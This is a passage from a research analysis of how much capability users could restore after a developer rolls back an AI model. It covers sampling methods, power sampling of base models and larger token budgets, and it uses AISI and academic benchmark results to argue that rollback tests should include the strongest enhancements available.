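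A rollback is therefore weakest as a safeguard on tasks whose results are easy to check accurately, such as formal proofs and code with thorough tests. Attacks on software can be among these tasks if the attacker has a private copy of the program to test exploits on. Against a live system, failed attempts may alert the defenders, which limits how many the attacker can make. Repeated attempts should restore much less capability on work such as a research plan or a forecast, where a wrong answer can look right until much later.

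Between these extremes, the effort of checking answers matters more than the effort of generating them. At a 2% success rate, someone who stops at the first success checks 50 answers on average. Automated tests may cost a few cents or dollars for all 50, but an expert who needs an hour per answer would take 50 hours, or 1,000 hours at a 0.1% success rate.

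## Going back to before reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection and voting choose among finished answers, while other methods change how the model writes them. These other methods matter most for the deepest kind of rollback, in which a developer discards reinforcement learning and restores the base model. Such a rollback seems severe, because the GPT-4 base model completed only 5% of METR's tasks as an agent. Since October 2025, several groups have reported that these methods restore much of the missing reasoning ability in small base models without further training, tests or a judge.

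### What the training changes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's solution to each problem, and the result determines the score. GRPO, the standard algorithm, has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They tested it before and after training on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The average answer doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and the word "Wait", which often comes before a check, went from 0.3 to 5.7 uses per answer. The answers also became more alike. Sixteen answers to the same problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before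 training and 3.2 after.

Many researchers think that this training mostly sharpens what is already there. On this view, a base model can already write good solutions but seldom does, and reinforcement learning makes them common. The main evidence is that the base model catches up when both versions get many attempts, as it did in a larger run by Zhang and colleagues:

| Attempts per AIME problem | Coverage, base model | Coverage, after reinforcement learning |
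|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Some of the coverage at 256 attempts may be luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Further evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, cited in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026). They improved mathematical reasoning with rewards that had little correlation with correctness, or even a negative one. Such rewards are very unlikely to have taught a model new mathematics. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities is still an open question, and Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can work out.

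If the sharpening view is right, going back to the base model reduces reliability more than ability, and sharpening the base model by other means would restore the reliability.

### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this at the time of use. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer, p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary sampling returns answer x with probability p(x). Karan and Du aim to return it with probability

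p(x)^α / Z

where α is greater than 1 and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible answers. They found that α = 4 worked best. At that value, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴, or 16, times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text. A temperature of 1/α raises the probability of each next token to the power α, but it does so without regard to what can follow that token. Take an invented case, similar to one that Karan and Du use. A model can begin with word A, which leads to a single answer with probability 40%, or with word B, which leads to three answers with probability 20% each:

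| Sampling method | The answer starting with A | Each answer starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 28% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 84% | 5% |

Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it usually picks B, the likelier first word. Sampling from the power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it usually picks A, which leads to the likeliest complete answer. In a mathematics problem, A could be an early step that leads to one high-probability solution, and B a step with many less likely continuations.

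### Rewriting an answer in parts

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that only compares two texts at a time, so that Z cancels out. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest up to the end of the block.
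3. It calculates the ratio [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)], where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The sampler needs only the model's own probabilities, not an answer key. The developer and anyone with a copy of the weights can access those probabilities, but a user of a hosted model may not be able to.

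Rewriting makes the model generate about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as a single answer, where N is the number of attempts per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the block size. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84 times. The multiple grows with answer length, so the same settings would require about 85 times as many tokens for an answer of 6,504 tokens, the average length after reinforcement learning in the AIME experiment.

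### The share that came back

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics, they report these scores on 500 competition problems (MATH500), the HumanEval programming problems and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model and sampling method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
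|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

With the base model as the earlier one, the result on MATH500 is:

Recovered share = (74.8 − 49.6) / (78.5 − 49.6) = 25.2 / 28.9 ≈ 87%

The same calculation gives 117% on HumanEval and 92% on GPQA. These shares are probably too high as forecasts for a real rollback. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, closes 67% of the gap on MATH500 by itself. If people had already used the base model at low temperature when it was new, its original score would be 69.0% and the recovered share 61%. The formula also requires the later model's score with power sampling, which Karan and Du do not report, and any gain from power sampling would lower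 the share. The HumanEval share is probably inflated further because the training covered only mathematics, whereas a commercial developer would train on programming too.

The other two models are less informative. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 score by only 0.6 points and cut the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so there was no successful training to match. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du report a base score of 49.8% on MATH500, but two later studies measured 36% and 39%.

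Power sampling also helped a little on a task without checkable answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another model compares replies to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 8.6. Reinforcement learning raised it to 7.6, and low-temperature sampling lowered it to 5.3. Exact verifiers can't help on such tasks, so even a small gain there widens the range of abilities that may be recoverable after a rollback.

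### Rewriting where the model is uncertain

A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, and rewriting from there changes the details but not the approach. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, choose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) suddenly rises. These tend to be decisions, such as which method of proof to use. Rewriting MATH500 answers 16 times from such a position produced about 10 different final answers on average, compared with 7 or 8 from positions with little or no rise.

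This change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 73.1% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 9.5% to 13.1% on the 2026 AIME problems, with the same number of attempts per block. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified tree of possible solutions, the number of attempts the sampler needs grows with the number of decisions in a solution. It can grow with the number of tokens if positions are random.

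Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same signal to speed up sampling in *Sample Where You Struggle*. Their sampler skips any block in which the model was never very uncertain, which applies to more than half of the blocks on HumanEval. In the remaining blocks, it starts rewriting just before an uncertain token and tries five versions at once. The faster of their two variants rewrites only within the current block. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this variant ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as the original method on MATH500 and 9.3 to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval.

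The best MATH500 score was 75.8%, although Guo and colleagues picked it from several settings after seeing the results. Over eight repeated runs, accuracy was higher than with the original sampler on MATH500 and about the same on HumanEval and GPQA.

Two other methods do not use rewriting. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks a short way ahead before it commits to a continuation, and *Power-SMC* (2026) develops 64 candidate answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. Their MATH500 scores with the same model are 75.8% and 74.2%. The recovered share on this benchmark has therefore hardly changed since 2025, but reaching it now takes less inference compute.

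### A few decisions per answer

In the AIME experiments, most of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning could be recovered by changing a small share of the base model's tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and its trained version side by side on the same text. Wherever the two differed on the most likely next token, the researchers inserted the trained version's choice, and the base model wrote everything else. The inserted tokens made up about 4% of the text and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

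The trained version usually begins its answers to these problems with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain from training. After a rollback, anyone who had seen the later model's answers could put that word into a prompt to recover part of the gain.

The rest of what reinforcement learning adds is harder to imitate. Simple rules for inserting "Wait" cut accuracy from 10.0% to between 0.3% and 6.3%, perhaps because a forced pause can interrupt reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Reproducing them would require running the reinforcement-trained model at every step, so a developer that restored a base model would also have to prevent the later weights from being used to guide it.

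Power sampling did much worse in these experiments than in Karan and Du's. On MATH500, the recovered shares were:

| Model | Base model | Base model, power sampling | After reinforcement learning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |

The results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues ran the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit of sharpening. That does not explain all of the difference, since Karan and Du's share is still 61% when calculated from a low-temperature starting point. The models and training runs also differed.

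On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B improved on the 2025 problems, from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely next token gave 13.3% with almost no extra compute. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with power sampling than without it. Long answers seem to be part of the problem. The share of answers that reached no conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Zhou and colleagues saw gains on AIME problems, but their models started from very low scores and none exceeded 13.1%.

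### Likely text and correct answers

Talwar and colleagues question whether these samplers reach the power distribution. In practice, Power-SMC and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler both search for likely text. In a test of Power-SMC, 64 candidates were equivalent to only about eight independent ones after 64 tokens, and by the end they had only six distinct beginnings among them. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepted almost only rewrites with a higher probability.

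A much simpler search did nearly as well as Power-SMC on mathematics. It generates 16 answers in parallel, keeps the four most likely after every 64 tokens, and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it reached 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC, 63.1% for low-temperature sampling and 39.0% for ordinary sampling. On GPQA, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC.

Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution closely. The base model they tried collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the distribution favours short answers.

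Power sampling looks stronger in comparisons at equal compute. Zhou and colleagues let best-of-n selection generate at least as many tokens as their own sampler used, then submitted the answer with the highest average token probability. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons at ordinary temperature and in five of six at low temperature. But this form of best-of-n chooses only among finished answers. Talwar and colleagues used a search that drops weak candidates before they are finished, and power sampling has little or no advantage over that kind of search on mathematics. This is bad news for a developer planning a rollback, because an ordinary programmer could restore much of the lost ability with a few lines of code.

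Sharpening can also make the final answer worse when it is chosen by a vote over many attempts. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, the most common wrong answer 25% of the time, and many other wrong answers otherwise. If sharpening raises the correct answer to 45% and the most common wrong answer to 50%, a single attempt is right more often, but the vote now picks the wrong answer.

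*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. In one setting, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 43% to 46%, but its average margin over the strongest wrong answer fell from +13 points to −7.

In one experiment, researchers drew eight answers to each problem and weighted each answer to imitate power sampling. Across three models and three benchmarks, the weighted choice did worse than a plain vote in seven of nine cases, once by 18.5 points. It still beat a single ordinary attempt in seven of nine. A gentler weighting based on each answer's rank removed the large losses. The experiment reweighted ordinary answers instead of running the power sampler, and its models had already been through further training. Still, the results suggest that someone who can run eight attempts at a question with a short answer should usually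 take a plain vote.

### Small models and single answers

The base models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and their reinforcement training used thousands of mathematics problems. Developers in 2026 train far larger models for much longer, on programming and long tasks with tools as well as mathematics. If such training adds abilities the base model almost never shows, sharpening will not restore them. No published experiment has tested this at that scale. Guo and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty is still confined to a few points in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

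All the benchmarks require a single written answer. An agent also runs commands and changes files, so rewriting its work from an earlier point means restoring the computer to the state it was in then. That is possible in a test environment but not on someone else's live system. With the original settings, a run of 100,000 tokens would also take about 1,300 times as much generation as an ordinary one. Rewriting only within the current block avoids most of this extra generation, but it cannot correct an early mistake that shows up much later. Zhou and colleagues list tool calls and the revision of partial solutions as future work.

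## Larger token budgets for older and newer models

An agent can't easily rewrite work it has already done on a live system, but its user can let it work for longer. The token budgets available after a rollback may be far larger than those developers allowed when the earlier model was new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured the performance gains from extra tokens for models of different ages.

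### Simulated networks at 10 and 100 million tokens

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 on two long cybersecurity exercises. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The other simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

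Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59%. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models also got further with the same budget. On the corporate network with 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

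AISI later ran Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, on the corporate network. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Suppose Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 only with 10 million tokens, then rolled back to it from Mythos Preview and allowed 100 million:

Recovered share = (16 − 9.8) / (22 − 9.8) = 6.2 / 12.2 ≈ 51%

Each 100-million-token average comes from about ten runs, so the share is a rough estimate. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining 6.2 steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about 930 million tokens to match Mythos Preview's 22 steps.

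GPT-4o is too far behind Opus 4.6 to catch up with a larger token budget. AISI ran it only up to 10 million tokens. If a tenfold increase in tokens also improved its progress by 59%, and it gained that same one step with each further tenfold increase, it would need more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens to complete the 9.8 steps that Opus 4.6 completed with 10 million.

Capability can also change between checkpoints of the same model. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the whole corporate exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the other simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Rolling back to the earlier checkpoint could therefore remove capability without changing the model's name.

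### What a long run costs and who benefits

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI ran them on its own short cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used its own tasks and allowed up to 1,000 turns. Larger budgets helped both groups, but the newer models kept gaining at high budgets, where the older ones gained less.

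According to AISI, many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered poorly from failures and had trouble planning over long periods, so giving them more tokens mostly raised the cost. AISI also used compaction so that models could keep working after filling their context window. AISI could not precisely separate the effects of model and scaffold, but comparing models in the same type of scaffold suggested that the ability to use a long run depends on the model.

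With AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the 930 million that Opus 4.6 might need to match Mythos Preview would cost about $1,100.

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure first falls, because very short runs rarely succeed, and later rises, because more tokens go to runs that can no longer recover. A model that levels off early should reach this turning point early, after which starting a new attempt would be better than extending the old one.

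### Results by domain

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's measurements beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models released from May 2025 to March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results on 71 short cyber tasks and the corporate network, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

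In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple ReAct loop, with a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Compaction began when the input exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct or how many points the answer had earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

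Each run was scored on its best submission, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. In runs without feedback, the score is therefore a form of coverage.

The table gives average gains in percentage points. They overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
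|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: research-level mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: long programming tasks | up to 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) | 14.2 | 28.3 |

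Larger budgets raised scores most in mathematics and expert knowledge, though the gain varied greatly between models. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so a model that consistently solves one more scores about 8 points higher.

Software tasks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when measured from a budget of 1 million tokens. A developer that tested an old checkpoint with 1 million tokens could therefore see a substantial improvement at 10 million, while one that had already used the largest usual budget would see very little. This is consistent with METR's preliminary finding that quadrupling an already large budget barely helped Opus 4.5.

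On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. More compute helps most when an agent can check its own work by running code or testing a solution, according to AISI, and medical conversations offer no such check. Repeated submissions raised the HealthBench score, but each of these runs was scored on its best answer, and models often followed a good answer with a worse one.

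Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models got feedback on whether their answers were right, and 9.3 points without it. Outside a test, such feedback is usually available only for work that a program can check.

### Where older models level off

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of its token budget, its score rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

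| Benchmark | Largest budget | Models still improving there |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 50 million | All ten |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| Corporate network | 100 million | Three of five, but not the oldest or the newest |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Generally the four later models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no feedback | 5 million | Only Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Some, with no clear pattern by age |
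| HealthBench | 10 million | None |

On the corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, plateaued at a low level, whereas the newest, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, plateaued because it had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued earlier than their successors, although this pattern was weaker without feedback.

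The plateau test is sensitive to chance. On FrontierMath, a model made 60 runs per feedback condition, so one late success is enough to count it as still improving. On TerminalBench, two or three late successes among several hundred runs are enough.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the slope of each curve, which is how much a model gained from each tenfold increase in tokens between its first successes and its plateau. They then compared the slopes with the models' release dates. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.94 on the short cyber tasks, where newer models almost always gained more. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. The evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets is therefore strong in cybersecurity, suggestive in mathematics and command-line work, and weak elsewhere.

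Models that predate these experiments also seem to have levelled off early. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, by joelbkr, reports that the most capable models of April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours of work on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers.

More tokens often cannot restore tasks that only the later model can solve. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, with the full budget available. For a task of average difficulty, they estimated how much the chance of this rose from the oldest model to the newest:

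| Benchmark | Increase in reach, oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 63 points |
| Short cyber tasks | 49 points |
| TerminalBench | 25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19 points |
| HealthBench | 10 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4 points |

After a rollback of about a year, the restored model would therefore be unable to solve many cyber tasks that the newer model can solve, even with 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model rolled back ten months could still solve almost every task that the newer model can, but less reliably. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a rollback could improve results on some tasks.

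The pattern reversed when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten short runs. Older models then tended to gain more than newer ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The correlation between gain and release date was strongest on TerminalBench, at −0.73. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 18.

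Newer models also have less to gain from a second try because they solve more tasks on the first. Still, someone who can check a restored model's answers should probably use extra tokens for separate attempts once each is long enough to make progress. Ten short runs overtook one long run at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Matching a newer model with more tokens

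AISI provides a full two-by-two comparison of models and budgets for its short cyber tasks. It uses METR's time-horizon measure, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The approximate results are:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Best models at the time | 2 hours | 14 hours |

With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model's time horizon rose well above the two hours that the best models reached with 2.5 million tokens. AISI does not say that the weaker model was older, so it is only a stand-in for an older model here. If its time horizon rose by a steady percentage with each doubling of tokens, it would have reached two hours with about 6 times the original budget and 2.6 hours with 10 times. A developer that based its level of concern on the newer model's score at 2.5 million tokens could therefore see the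 weaker model exceed that level after a tenfold increase in tokens.

The weaker model remained far behind when both had 50 million tokens. Measured in hours, it recovered (4 − 0.67) / (14 − 0.67), or 25%, of the gap. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, it recovered 59%, because going from 40 minutes to 4 hours takes 2.6 doublings and reaching 14 hours takes 4.4. The share in hours better indicates how much long work the rollback prevents, while the share in doublings relates more directly to the pace of progress.

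At 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Going from two hours to fourteen takes 2.8 doublings, or 112 to 140 days at the faster rate. A leading model about four months old could therefore use 50 million tokens to match the newest model's result at 2.5 million, but a six-month-old model would fall short. This estimate assumes that the trend held steadily over the past year, and it applies only to AISI's cyber tasks.

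AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly compares scaffolds. In late 2024, the best outside scaffold raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a simple loop. Even the newest and strongest models scored lower in the simple loop than the previous generation's best agent. Users who went back one generation at that time but kept the best scaffold would have had a stronger system than the withdrawn model in its simple loop.

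In AISI's most recent tests for that report, the gap was closing. This may be because scaffolds add less to newer models, because scores had neared the benchmark's maximum, or because scaffold builders had not caught up with the latest models.

### The exchange rate between training and inference compute

More generally, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could make up for about a tenfold cut in training compute by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute. Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that using inference compute well can be more effective than making the model larger. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that this study and one by Brown and colleagues showed that smaller models given more inference compute can match or exceed larger ones.

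*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates from recent models that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. By this estimate, an earlier model trained with r times less compute would need about r^1.4 times as much inference compute to match the later one. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

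The table works this out for one year's growth in training compute (5 times) and for two years' growth (25 times):

| Orders of inference compute per order of training compute | 5 times less training compute | 25 times less training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the low end of the 2023 range | 5 times the inference compute | 25 times |
| 1.16, from Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | about 6.4 times | about 40 times |
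| 1.4, Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | about 9.5 times | about 90 times |
| 2, the high end of the 2023 range | 25 times | 625 times |

The second row is there because the published token counts do not support the stated rate of 1.4. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

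Ruiloba Portilla combined test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands by training compute and their runs into eight bands by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination and found where each curve crossed 70%. The main rate comes from this single comparison on one benchmark. On a test of reasoning over long texts, a similar comparison at lower levels of training compute gave a rate of about 1.

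The method probably makes a rollback look easier to reverse than it is. It groups models by training compute, regardless of release date, so the best performers in a lower band may be recent small models that benefited from newer training methods. An older checkpoint with the same training compute would usually be weaker and need more tokens. Errors in Epoch AI's outside estimates of training compute would also change the rate.

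Token counts can overstate the extra compute required. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the standard rules for efficient training, a model with ten times less training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. If it used 14.4 times as many tokens as the larger model, it would need only about 4.6 times as much compute. When both checkpoints are the same size, a rollback doesn't reduce the compute per token.

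Inference is becoming cheaper, but only some of the savings apply to an old checkpoint. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary very widely. Better hardware accounts for some of this decline, and it also makes old models cheaper to run. The decline also comes from replacing large models with smaller ones that score as well, which doesn't help a developer that has restored the large one.

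### Tasks where no budget is enough

A model can fail a long task only because its token budget runs out. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. No model completed the corporate network exercise with less than 30 million tokens, so an old test with a budget of 2 million could not have shown whether a model was capable of it.

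Other failures remain no matter how long the model works. Ruiloba Portilla's data group models by the half-year of their release, and in every group scores flatten or fall beyond some number of tokens, although the best-scoring models on most benchmarks have used more tokens over time. The highest-token runs come from different models than the rest, so the flattening is only indirect evidence of what happens when one model gets a larger budget. The data also exclude methods that run a model several times and select among the attempts.

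How well tokens can replace training also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Giving both models more tokens would widen the gap between them on SciCode and narrow it on tau2-bench. These estimates are based on only two reasoning settings per model.

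A formula from Roberts and colleagues shows how a limit can arise when a model makes repeated attempts. They fitted it to 106 small models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on eight simple tasks:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log(coverage), so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. More attempts shrink the last term from G at one attempt towards zero, but do not affect the terms for model size and training data.

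Suppose an earlier model's size and data terms add up to Δ more than the later model's. To match one attempt by the later model, the earlier one needs

k = (1 − Δ/G)^(−1/γ)

attempts. If γ were 0.5, a shortfall of half of G would take 4 attempts to make up, nine-tenths of G would take 100, and 99% of G would take 10,000. If Δ is equal to G or larger, no number of attempts is enough.

This limit follows from the chosen formula, and Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second formula without one. The second formula gives every task a nonzero chance of success on each attempt, so coverage approaches 100% as attempts increase. Both formulas lead to similar advice, which is to train smaller models on more data if they will make many attempts. But their predictions differ on what an older model could eventually do, and the answer depends on whether its success rate on the remaining tasks is tiny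 or exactly zero.

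## What a rollback aimed at capability has to cover besides the weights

A developer can measure what an earlier model can do with the help available today, even if the model's ultimate limit stays unknown. The result depends heavily on how much of that help the test includes.

### One rollback, four scores

In an invented example, a later model solves 70% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its developer goes back to an earlier model that solved 30% with its original scaffold and token budget. Each row of the table adds something to the row above. The costs are based on $2 for an ordinary attempt.

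| Help given to the earlier model | Score | Recovered share | Cost per task | Limit of concern 50% | Limit of concern 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold and budget | 30% | 0% | $2 | 20 points below | 40 points below |
| Current scaffold | 45% | 37.5% | $2 | 5 points below | 25 points below |
| Ten times the tokens | 52% | 55% | $20 | 2 points above | 18 points below |
| Ten such attempts and a verifier | 60% | 75% | $200 | 10 points above | 10 points below |

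The recovered share of the 40-point gap doubles from the second row to the last. This takes a verifier and more money, but no change to the weights or the scaffold.

If the developer's limit of concern is 70%, the rolled-back model stays under it in every row, though by only 10 points in the last. If the limit is 50%, the model stays under it with the current scaffold but exceeds it once a user pays for ten times the tokens. With the 50% limit, a developer relying on the score from the earlier model's release would believe the model was 20 points under, while a user who spent $200 per task would get a score 10 points over.

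All these shares compare the earlier model with the later one's 70%, the score that caused the alarm. The later model would also score higher with more tokens and attempts. If the same help raised its score to 90%, the last share would fall to 30/60, or 50%, but the earlier model would still score 60%, which exceeds the lower limit.

### Testing each candidate again

The developer could also go back further. Suppose it has three candidate checkpoints, a limit of concern of 50%, and a rule that the chosen checkpoint must score at least 10 points below that limit:

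| Checkpoint | Score on file from its release | Current scaffold, original budget | Current scaffold, ten long attempts, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release back | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Two releases back | 24% | 37% | 51% |
| Three releases back | 19% | 26% | 38% |

By its scores on file, the most recent candidate passes. With the current scaffold and the original budget, it fails, but the second candidate passes. With the current scaffold and the extra attempts, only the third passes. A test that left out the extra attempts would therefore have led the developer to restore the second candidate, which can exceed the limit.

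Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. For a rollback, testers would fit a scaffold to each candidate checkpoint, with the later model's help if it writes better scaffolds. They would also try the candidate's original scaffold, since Claude Opus 4.1 did worse on CORE-Bench after switching to a newer one.

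The test budget should match what a determined user could afford, which may be far more than ordinary customers spend. The developer also needs to test at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising at the largest one. The first candidate gained 7 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. If another tenfold increase added as much, it would reach 59% even without the verifier. Where users could check answers, the developer should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

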